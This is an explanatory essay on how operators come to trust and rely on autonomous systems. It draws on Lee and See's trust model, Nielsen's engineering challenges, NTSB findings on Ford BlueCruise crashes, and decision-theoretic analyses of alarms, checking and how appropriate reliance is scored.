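# Trust in autonomous systems: how operators come to rely on machines that decide, and what justifies it

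## Trust, reliance and the four engineering challenges

Researchers in psychology, engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) investigate trust in autonomous systems. They want to know how people come to rely on machines that choose their own actions, why so many rely on them too much or too little, and what evidence would justify relying on them. These machines include aircraft autopilots, driver assistance, diagnostic aids in hospitals and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises such a machine, or can override it while it works.

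### Automation, trust and trustworthiness

Automation is a broader term than autonomy. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes both thermostats and autopilots. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal, within set conditions, without step-by-step human commands. There is no sharp line between the two. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, defines autonomy as the capability to sense and operate in an environment "with some level of independence". It adds that an autonomous system may consist of automated functions and need not be able to adapt. On this view, autonomy comes in degrees, and the more of it a system has, the less its performance depends on human involvement.

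A car with hands-free driving is toward the low end of that scale. Ford's BlueCruise, in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, and on certain highways the driver may let go of the wheel. The driver still has to watch the road, spot hazards and take over when the automation fails. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the system after two fatal crashes in early 2024. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), describes the rules the system follows in unusual detail.

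Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore matters only when something can go wrong and the person has something to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and others equate it with the state of depending on someone. Lee and See chose "attitude" to separate trust from reliance, which means letting the machine act or following its advice. They adopt Ajzen and Fishbein's model, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, trust can't be inferred from behaviour alone. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch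 it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A nurse may use the infusion pump that the hospital bought even if she doesn't trust it.

A machine's trustworthiness is its actual fitness for a given task under given conditions. Engineers sometimes use the word more broadly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a research workshop report, defines it by four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first definition includes conditions because, as the report points out, most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within carefully set limits, called the operational design domain. For hands-free BlueCruise, that domain is limited-access highways with detailed mapping, lanes neither too narrow nor too wide, and no tight curves. BlueCruise's trustworthiness can therefore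 be judged only for a specified road, speed, light level and obstacle.

An operator overtrusts a system when trust exceeds what the system can do, and undertrusts it (Lee and See's word is "distrust") when trust falls short. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the matching behaviours of misuse, which is relying on automation where it is unsuitable, and disuse, which is rejecting or neglecting automation that is suitable. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused an automated navigation system by failing to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but neither always does, because trust alone does not determine whether an operator relies on a system.

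Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the event being detected is. Suppose a building has a fire on one day in 10,000, and its detector catches 99 percent of fires but also sounds on one fireless day in a hundred. Only about one alarm in a hundred will then mean a fire. A person who learns to ignore that detector is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore it when there is a fire. Designers of automatic braking face the same problem.

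### Calibration, resolution and specificity

"Too much" and "too little" are crude descriptions, and Lee and See offer three finer ones.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. If a commuter expects her navigation app to predict her arrival time to within ten minutes, and it does, her trust is well calibrated. She would be overtrusting the app if she relied on it to catch trains with two minutes to spare.

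Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. Suppose a man tries three dictation programs, which get one word wrong in a hundred, one in twenty and one in four, and he considers all of them "pretty good". His trust has poor resolution. Lee and See plot capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal, and poor resolution is a nearly flat line, where a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. That line can still cross the diagonal, so the man may happen to be right about one program and wrong about the others.

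Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, mode or moment instead of the whole system. A cook who trusts her oven's timer but not its thermostat shows functional specificity. If she trusts the thermostat even less in the first ten minutes after she switches the oven on, she also shows temporal specificity. A cook who just thinks the oven is good shows neither kind.

The graph assumes that trust and capability share a scale, but they have no natural one. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and capability by a failure rate, and there is no standard way to decide which score on a seven-point scale matches one failure in 10,000 miles. It is easier to judge whether trust and capability change in the same direction. If capability drops and trust stays the same, something has gone wrong, whatever the units.

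### Nielsen's list

Why should good calibration be so hard to reach with autonomous systems in particular? One answer comes from engineering practice. In 2018 Paul Nielsen was director of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense. Nielsen (2018), in *V&V for Autonomous Systems in a Lifecycle Approach to Securing Trust*, listed four challenges for building autonomous systems: complexity, connectedness, functional allocations and trust. (V&V is verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its specification and that it serves its purpose.)

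This is a practitioner's list from a talk, not a tested theory. Each heading comes with a handful of bullet points, and Nielsen offered no argument that the four are complete or independent of one another. Three years earlier, in *The Challenges of Building and Testing Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Nielsen (2015) had already called trust a central concern, but without the four-part list. The four are also different kinds of thing. Complexity and connectedness are properties of a machine, functional allocation is a decision that designers make, and trust, at least when humans do the trusting, is an attitude that the other three all affect. The list is most useful for showing where difficulties come from. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also begins from growing complexity and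 interconnectedness.

### Complexity and connectedness

In Nielsen's sense, a system is complex when its many parts interact and produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Ten components make 45 pairs that might affect one another. Nielsen also points out that suppliers update these components continuously and out of step with each other. If each of the ten can be in either of two versions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a test team will have tried a few of them. It also becomes hard to say where the system ends, and therefore what a test of it should include.

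Even in ordinary software, faults tend to be found late. Nielsen presented figures from studies of government and industry projects in which 70 percent of flaws enter during the requirements and design stages, but only 3.5 percent are found then. About 21 percent are found in operation, when operators encounter them.

The Mach-E shows what this means for a driver. The car has one mid-range and four short-range radars, a forward camera, a camera that watches the driver, detailed maps and a torque sensor in the steering wheel. Several features use these, each under its own rules. Adaptive cruise control slows the car for traffic ahead, but Ford designed it not to respond to stationary vehicles (those the sensors have never registered as moving) when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless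 sudden braking at highway speed. Automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, acts only when radar and camera data together give high confidence that there is a hazard. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of the technology to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed, at night, with other traffic manoeuvring nearby. The driver can also switch emergency braking off for the rest of a trip, and BlueCruise will keep working without it.

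Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the car can therefore drive hands-free even though cruise control will not slow for a stationary car in the lane and emergency braking may not act either. Both Fords were in this range, at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, when they struck stationary vehicles. This can happen without any part malfunctioning. Each rule has a reason, but together they leave a gap in the car's protection against hitting stationary vehicles.

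The NTSB found warnings in the owner's manual that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system and that the car may fail to detect unlit vehicles at night, but no specific statement of the 65 mph rule. Drivers would not have learned the rule from experience either. A driver who has watched the car brake smoothly behind traffic that slows and stops has learned how it responds to vehicles its sensors have detected moving, but not how it responds to a car that was stationary all along. To trust the system with the right specificity, the driver would have to distinguish these two cases, which look alike through the windscreen.

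Connectedness adds parts that the manufacturer does not own. Nielsen observed that new interfaces become normal and the boundary of the system keeps moving. Connections also create coupling, which means that a fault or a change on one side can spread to the other. His example was ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. A crew's picture of the traffic around them comes to depend on equipment in other aircraft. Each connection also adds to the attack surface, the points at which an intruder could break in or feed in false data. According to AFCEA's *Increased Autonomy Is Here*, the military communications association's account of one of his speeches, Nielsen drew the lesson from the internet that a vulnerability anywhere is a vulnerability everywhere. More connections also bring more information that somebody has to read.

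The Ford depends on an outside company for its detailed road maps. Hands-free driving works only on roads with that mapping, and only while the owner pays for a subscription. An out-of-date map or a lapsed subscription could change what the car does on a familiar road even though nobody has touched the car. The optional speed-limit feature combines map data with signs that the forward camera reads, and the camera takes precedence when the two disagree. If the owner consents, the car also sends data to Ford over a wireless link. An attacker might be able to use that link to break into the car's systems, though the NTSB did not list an intrusion among the probable causes of the two crashes.

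Complexity and connectedness both prevent the operator from understanding the whole system, and they can make earlier test results a poor description of the current system.

Lee and See argue that people use trust to decide how much to rely on automation when it is too complex to understand fully in practice and no procedure covers the situation. An engineer can work out the 65-to-80 band from the NTSB's report, but a driver at dusk has only a coloured icon on the instrument panel and a general impression of how the car has behaved so far.

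AFCEA reports Nielsen's warning that a military system which learns continuously will never again be the system that passed its operational test. Farrell and colleagues add that test results can go stale even if the machine does not change, because operation may drift outside the assumptions behind the tests. *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), says that when developers freeze an AI component before delivery, acceptance testing may look much as it always did. But the component remains fragile to changes in context, so someone has to watch for drift in the field. The Mach-E is closer to this case than to Nielsen's continuously learning system. Both crashed cars ran the factory-installed version of BlueCruise, which was still the latest. Their surroundings varied, and in Philadelphia they included a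 work zone where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph, which did not by itself restrict hands-free driving.

Sifakis and Harel (2022) take the strongest position in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, arguing that complexity makes the traditional model-based techniques unworkable. In these techniques, engineers check a design against a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. If Sifakis and Harel are right, the manufacturer as well as the driver may struggle to know whether the system is trustworthy.

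### Functional allocation and the four kinds of trust

Functional allocation, more often called function allocation, is the division of tasks, decisions and authority between people and machines. Nielsen expected this division to change over a system's life, and sometimes while the system is running. He thought safe modes were desirable and raised the possibility of working by "commander's intent", the military practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to achieve it.

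The division of labour between BlueCruise and the driver can change during a trip. In hands-free mode the driver must stay attentive. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system changes to a hands-required mode, and the driver must also hold the wheel. This mode works on any road with suitable lanes and allows cruise speeds up to 113 mph. After fifteen seconds without any force on the wheel, the system gives a first warning. Different icons mark the two modes, and the driver has to notice the change.

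Parasuraman and Riley used the term "automation abuse" for designers automating functions, and managers introducing them, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. They argued that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. When an operator makes a bad decision, the cause may therefore lie in a role that nobody designed. Schemes for dividing tasks differ a good deal in how they try to prevent such abuse.

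Trust itself Nielsen divided into four relations: humans trusting systems, systems trusting themselves, systems trusting other systems, and systems trusting humans. Only humans trusting systems is trust in Lee and See's sense. In the other relations the word is shorthand for the weight that a design gives to a source of information, and the Ford contains an instance of each:

- The confidence that emergency braking requires before it acts is a form of the system trusting its own perception.
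- The precedence of the camera over the map is a rule about trusting other systems.
- The camera on the steering column governs how far the system trusts the human. It triggers an alert after the driver has looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds, and a brief glance forward resets the clock.

Humans trusting systems is the main subject of what follows, and the other relations come in where they affect it.

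The NTSB found overreliance on the automation in both crashes, which is a finding about the drivers' conduct rather than their trust in it. In San Antonio, investigators found that the car's infotainment system had distracted the driver, who was not monitoring the automation. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit. Overtrust is a plausible explanation for San Antonio but a weaker one for Philadelphia, because a drunk driver looking at a phone may stop watching the road without having any opinion about what the car can do.

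Familiarity can raise trust in a machine whether or not the machine merits it, which is a reason to question Nielsen's advice on trust. In the speech that AFCEA reports, he called familiarity the easiest way to build trust, noting that nobody thinks twice about boarding an aircraft that flies mostly on autopilot. He may well be right about how trust grows, but trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, not habit or reputation alone. Airline passengers' habit is backed by a very long record of safe flights, whereas a driver who has had some uneventful months with BlueCruise may never have approached a stationary car at 70 mph with the system on.

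### What engineers report in 2026

Nielsen's list is eight years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. Two publications from June 2026 show how much of the list engineers would still accept. Farrell and colleagues report the discussions of 30 participants at a June 2024 workshop built around 11 case studies, including a fire-fighting drone, a nuclear inspection robot and a hospital triage assistant. The INCOSE issue includes a survey of current work by members of the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US network of universities.

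Complexity remains a challenge, described in almost the same words Nielsen used. Farrell and colleagues call integration a major difficulty, because teams often develop subsystems independently and the combination then behaves in ways that are hard to predict. The INCOSE paper describes "surprise interaction effects", particularly where operators are closely involved, and calls for tests that cover the people as well as the machine. Connectedness also remains a challenge, under other names. Farrell and colleagues discuss interactions with other autonomous systems, which may be cooperative or adversarial, and the INCOSE paper raises concerns about attack surfaces once AI systems begin to face hostile AI systems.

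On allocation, the workshop found that predictability and transparency are hardest to achieve when people and machines share authority over decisions. The INCOSE publication calls for handoffs between humans and AI to become a core concern of systems engineering. Trust has, if anything, become a more prominent concern. Farrell and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a problem in every topic they cover, and they judge existing certification standards poorly suited to systems that adapt and learn.

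The INCOSE paper also describes a problem that Nielsen's slides do not single out. People of widely varying experience use generative AI tools directly, without the buffer that an AI component has inside a drone, where physics damps erratic behaviour and trained professionals are at the controls.

This agreement is expert opinion, from people who verify and integrate such systems for a living and could be expected to find that work difficult. Farrell and colleagues concede that many of their points also apply to conventional systems, and claim only that they are more pressing when machines make decisions with little human oversight. The INCOSE publication reports that some colleagues are more sceptical and consider the alarm about novel AI risks overblown or at least misdirected, since aerospace and defence systems have included non-deterministic decision-making for decades. Neither publication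 measures how often any of the four challenges causes harm.

INCOSE states in a single sentence that many systems designed to combine human and AI strengths fail once the two work together. This claim rests on research findings and not on workshop discussion alone. A designer who knows how well the person and the machine each perform still does not know how well they will perform together.

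## Models of how trust forms and when relying is rational

How well a person and a machine perform together depends partly on when the person lets the machine act. Psychologists have modeled how operators make that choice, and decision theory provides ways to calculate how they should. Some behavior that looks like blind faith or stubbornness is reasonable given the possible consequences of each choice and their probabilities.

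Lee and See model trust as a loop. An operator takes in information about a machine, forms beliefs about it, comes to trust it to some degree and decides whether to rely on it. The outcome gives her new information, and the loop repeats.

### What an operator can know about a machine

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds, which they take from experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended.

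A driver using BlueCruise gets information about its performance each time the car slows behind traffic. The 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles is information about its process, and the manual's warning about collision avoidance is information about its purpose.

People fill gaps in what they know about a machine by inference, as when a driver concludes from smooth braking (performance) that the car recognises obstacles (process). According to Lee and See, trust suffers when these inferences conflict with one another or with what the machine then does, and trust with a single basis is more fragile than trust with several. Much of their support for this comes from research on trust between people, including couples, so applying it to pumps and autopilots requires assuming that trust in machines works similarly.

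In 1987, Bonnie Muir borrowed from a theory of close relationships to argue that trust in a machine grows in stages. People first find its behaviour predictable, then come to think it dependable, and finally have faith in it. When she and Moray tested this in work published in 1996, they found the reverse order, with faith important early on. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, so they had a basis for faith before they saw it work. Lee and See treat the three as kinds of information instead of stages. Trust then starts from whatever information is available, which may be a brochure for one operator and a machine already running for another. This account fits either order, but it no longer predicts which one will occur.

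Information about how an agent works can also lead people to trust it more or less than its performance warrants. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent that moved in neat rows, wandered at random, or went straight from one target to the next. An earlier analysis by Dekarske and Joshi had linked higher trust to more capable agents and to agents whose strategy was easier to read. But the straight-to-target strategy looked much like random wandering, although it performed very well. An operator who prefers machines she can follow may therefore choose one that performs worse.

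Lee and See describe a related choice for designers. The most capable algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when to rely on it, so a simpler, weaker one might give better results in use. They leave open how often this happens.

### Analysis, analogy and feeling

The same information can affect trust in different ways. One is analytic, in which the operator uses evidence to estimate how likely the machine is to succeed and what she stands to gain or lose. Lee and See think this is a better account of how operators should form trust than of how they do, because even experts seldom make such calculations on the job.

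The analogical route is quicker. The operator places the machine in a category and trusts it as she trusts other members, or she goes by rules and reputation. People trust a bridge engineer they have never met because they trust the profession's training and regulation. Gossip can affect trust in a similar way. False alarms tend to make people respond more slowly to a warning, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that a rumour understating the false-alarm rate could counteract this. The danger is that people can choose the wrong category, as when someone assumes that a chatbot with a doctor's manner has a doctor's knowledge.

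Trust also involves feeling. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as they adopted computers in the 1980s, recorded a boiler operator's unease at losing the sounds, smells and colours he had used to judge how the boiler was running. Lee and See give feeling the largest role in their model, where trust is ultimately an emotional response and emotion influences analysis more than the reverse.

Lee and See's most striking evidence comes from gambling experiments. Before healthy players could say which choices were risky, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to make one. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. These experiments make a good case that feeling guides choice under uncertainty, but none of the participants was supervising a machine. Lee and See acknowledge that little research had examined how a display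 affects an operator's feelings, so the claim that emotion dominates trust in automation is better taken as a hypothesis.

More direct evidence shows that appearances affect trust. In a survey of over 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A designer can add an address or a picture without making the system more reliable, so trust gained this way is not warranted.

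### The loop and its trap

In Lee and See's model, the operator's trust, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on together determine whether she intends to rely on it. A shortage of time or a wrong setting can still prevent her from doing what she intended. If she hands over control, she sees how the machine performs and adjusts her beliefs.

An operator who distrusts a machine may never learn that it is reliable, because she would have to use it to find out. Suppose two operators at a milk-pasteurising plant can each run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, which is in fact very good. Each uses the controller if her trust in it is at least 5 out of 10. One starts at 5.2 and the other at 4.8. After a week, the first has watched the controller hold the flow steady, and her trust has risen to 7. The second has seen only her own work,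 so her trust is still 4.8. Lee and See suggest that feedback of this kind explains why some operators settle into fully automatic or fully manual control, and why people differ so much.

How easily an operator can regain trust in a machine she has stopped relying on depends on whether she can still observe its decisions. A display that highlights possible targets keeps working whether or not she follows it, so she can compare its marks with what she sees herself. She can't observe a pump controller this way while she is running the pump. That may be why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment when the automation became more reliable again. One remedy would be for the controller to display what it would do while a person has control.

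The loop can also drive trust too high. An operator who trusts a machine highly checks it less often, notices fewer of its faults and so trusts it more. Whether she trusts it too little or too much, she lacks the evidence that would correct her. Undertrust tends to reduce output or add work a little at a time, whereas overtrust may do no harm for years and then cause an accident.

Lee and Moray also measured how quickly trust changes. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and the pump failed in one trial on one day and in every trial on another. Dekarske and colleagues give the form of the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings:

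Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial, t−1 is the one before, a(t) is random variation, and the other letters are weights estimated from the data. The first term carries part of the operator's trust over from the previous trial. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers her trust by two points. Leaving aside the terms for the previous trial's performance and fault, her trust is still 1.2 points lower after one good trial, 0.7 after two and 0.4 after three.

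It is sensible for an operator's trust to depend partly on earlier trials, because when failures are random, a long record predicts performance better than the last trial does. Relying on that record becomes a problem when the machine changes. After a software update, for example, the operator's trust may still be based on how the old version performed.

Lee and See report that a time-series equation of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. That is a close fit for a psychological model, but the data came from one simulated plant. Dekarske and colleagues add that the instructions in the 1992 study asked participants to assess the plant's performance, which may have led them to base their trust ratings on performance alone.

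### Trust against self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to use a machine must also consider the alternative, which is usually to do the job herself. Lee and Moray therefore compared operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability. Those with high self-confidence and low trust tended towards manual control, and those with low self-confidence tended towards the automatic controller. Similarly, Kantowitz and colleagues found in 1997 that a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they felt confident, than in an unfamiliar one.

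The comparison is rational in form, since it makes sense to give a task to whoever does it better, but either estimate can be wrong. Suppose a navigation aid gives a bad direction at one junction in 20, and a driver knows this exactly. She believes that she goes wrong at one in 50, when the true figure is one in 10. Her trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated, but she still disuses it. Better information about the aid would not help her, because her mistake is about herself. In an example of this from 1993, Liu, Fuld and Wickens found that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

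*Trust in automation: integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) divides trust into three layers, which help explain why two people can react differently to the same machine. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how risky the task is, how busy the person is and how confident she feels about doing it herself. Learned trust comes from what she has heard about a system and from her own experience of it. Lee and See's loop mainly describes how learned trust changes. The other two layers affect where learned trust starts and whether the operator switches the machine on at all.

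Lee and See cite evidence that people with high dispositional trust do not necessarily miss more automation failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. At the least, it would be unwise to pick operators by a personality test and expect fewer missed failures.

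### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

Take an alarm that, like the fire detector, watches for something rare. It sounds for 99 percent of faults and also in 5 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong, and a fault is present in one case in 1,000. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy cases. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are therefore genuine, or about 2 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

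P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

Whether an operator should ignore such an alarm depends on how the effort of responding compares with the damage an unattended fault would do. If responding takes one unit of effort and always prevents the damage, it is worthwhile only when the damage would be equivalent to more than about 51 units. A worker who has crossed the plant dozens of times and found nothing can reasonably stop going if only a few litres of milk are at stake, but he should keep going if the boiler might burst.

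In one of the 94,906 cases where the alarm was silent, there was a fault. Operators are therefore justified in trusting the alarm almost completely when it is silent but very little when it sounds, and a single rating of trust would obscure this difference. In 2001, Joachim Meyer drew a related distinction between relying on an indication that all is well and complying with a warning.

Designers usually choose the setting that gives an alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates when it is judged alone. *Systems with Human Monitors*, which analyzes alarms paired with a human monitor, shows that this setting is not the best for the two combined.

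To see why, suppose the designer makes the alarm less sensitive, so that it catches 90 percent of faults and sounds in only 0.5 percent of healthy cases. In 100,000 cases there are now 90 genuine alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 15 percent are genuine. If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as responding to an alarm, an operator has reason to ignore the original alarm but answer the less sensitive one. She then catches 90 of the 100 faults, compared with none using the original alarm.

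### When checking pays

Many machines give no alarm and simply produce an answer or carry out an action, and the operator must decide whether to check it. Let p be the machine's reliability, meaning the chance that it is right in a given case. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

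Checking a machine's decision is worthwhile when the average loss that a check prevents is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs 5 and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error costs 1,000. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8, which is more than it costs. If the machine is right 99.5 percent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 4, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is a reliability of 99.375 percent.

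Over 1,000 cases, the machine that is 99.5 percent accurate makes five errors. An operator who never checks loses 5,000. One who checks every case spends 5,000 on checks and still misses one error on average, for a total loss of 6,000. Never checking therefore loses less, even though it catches none of the machine's errors.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made essentially this argument about complacency in 2000. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once, so even on the best possible schedule she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. The investigator would have to show that she looked less often than the likelihood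 and consequences of failure warranted. Moray later called monitoring "eutactic" when it is as frequent as those risks warrant.

The argument is good and puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it does not show that operators usually monitor well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal pattern of looking and compares it with how participants behaved in an earlier flight-simulation experiment. The best strategy in that task was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the simple formula reliability can determine the best choice. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others and departed from the optimum, at least at first, but they improved with practice.

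The checking formula also assumes that the person who spends time checking is the one who bears the loss from an error. When a hospital pharmacist checks a machine's prescription, the pharmacist spends the time, but the patient is harmed if an error gets through. Skipping the check may therefore suit the pharmacist even when it is wrong. A manager who sets tight quotas can cause pharmacists to skip checks they should make, even if nobody misjudges the machine.

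The operator also needs to know how reliable the machine is, and small differences in reliability are hard to learn from experience. Suppose she checks 80 cases and finds no errors. The chance of that is about 67 percent if the machine is 99.5 percent reliable and 45 percent if it is 99 percent reliable. Her clean record barely helps her tell which machine she has, although she should check the less reliable one and not the other.

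If she stops checking altogether, she is back in the trap that Lee and See describe, this time through overreliance. The formula includes only the benefit of possibly catching an error today, but a check also shows whether the machine is still reliable enough to leave unchecked, which matters if its software or surroundings may have changed. Some spot checks can therefore be worth making even when the errors each one is likely to catch would not justify it.

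### Scoring appropriate reliance

The simplest score for how well people rely on a machine is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the machine's. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers have used such counts to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two are different.

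An average agreement rate does not measure either. Suppose a diagnostic aid gives yes-or-no answers on 100 cases and is right in 80. Three doctors use it:

| Doctor | Agrees with the aid | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 80 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Carla | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

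Anna knows when the aid is wrong, while Ben would do better to follow it every time. Yet both agree with the aid at the same rate, which matches its accuracy and so might look like calibration. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires two scores, one for following correct advice and one for rejecting wrong advice. Carla has a perfect score on the first and zero on the second, and nothing she did in these cases suggests that she was judging the advice.

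Anna may also agree with the aid without relying on it, if she would have given the same diagnosis anyway. To rule this out, the experimenter can ask for her answer before showing the advice and count only the cases where the two differ. The first score then becomes the share of her initial errors that she corrects when the aid is right, and the second becomes the share of her correct initial answers that she keeps when the aid is wrong. This measures reliance more cleanly, but Anna has to decide first, which she may not do at work and which could change how she treats the advice. The method also doesn't suit a driver supervising a car, who has no initial answer to record.

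People's ability to reject wrong advice is also hard to measure when the machine is highly reliable. If an aid is right 99 percent of the time, 100 cases will contain about one piece of wrong advice, and a person's response to one case is weak evidence of that ability. An experimenter can plant more errors, but then participants are using a machine that deserves less reliance than the real one.

Both scores also rely on hindsight. An operator who accepts wrong advice from a highly reliable machine, with no sign of a problem, scores lower despite making a reasonable decision. Guo and colleagues (2024) avoid this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows the value of each outcome. This standard is fairer, provided those values can be specified.

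None of these scores measures trust itself, so Dekarske and colleagues asked participants directly how much they trusted the agent. Self-reports are also limited, because people may not know how they will act until they have to.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Lee and See's definition of trust allows the trusted "agent" to be a machine. A well-known argument in philosophy would rule this out. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them. On this view, a car that fails to brake can disappoint and injure its driver but can't betray her, because it never had any goodwill towards her.

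Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own, while loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people. Trust between people, unlike trust in machines, is also mutual, because each person may know what the other thinks of her and act accordingly.

An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000 suggests that people delegate to machines and to other people for partly different reasons. Participants could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller, or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. When they thought they themselves seemed untrustworthy, they were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but not to the machine. Yet in both conditions trust developed similarly and fell quickly when performance declined.

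One reply is that a machine embodies the intentions of the people who designed it. A driver can trust Ford to have told her what the car will not do, and she can feel betrayed if it has not. This explains the feeling of betrayal, but it means that she is trusting the manufacturer rather than the car. Another reply is that people attribute motives to machines anyway, particularly to machines that speak. That explains how people come to feel something like trust, but it doesn't show that machines are appropriate things to trust.

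A better defence is that psychologists need a word for the attitude that leads an operator to switch on an autopilot or leave it off, and "reliance" already means the behaviour. Baier's followers could ask psychologists to call the attitude "confidence" instead, but that would not change the alarm or checking calculations. The objection is a good one against anyone who applies findings about friends or married couples to machines without retesting them, and against design that encourages people to treat a product as a loyal companion.

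### Is calibration the right aim?

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, argue that calibrating trust in technology is now a better aim than raising it, because systems are everywhere and users often can't tell what those systems can do. For many years, people who wanted others to adopt a technology had tried to raise trust in it. The researchers surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition, either for policing or for payments, and compared their answers to a nine-item trust questionnaire with how they described their trust in words. They suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high. Complete trust may be a sign of overtrust, and strong distrust may be a sign of undertrust and of possible problems with the system.

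The general aim is sound, but the target range does not follow from it. If a facial recognition system misidentifies many people, strong distrust of it is correct. Beltrão and colleagues do say that scores need interpreting in context. Their participants were judging hypothetical systems they had never used, so the scores describe the attitudes that people bring to a system and can't be used to tell whether those attitudes are right.

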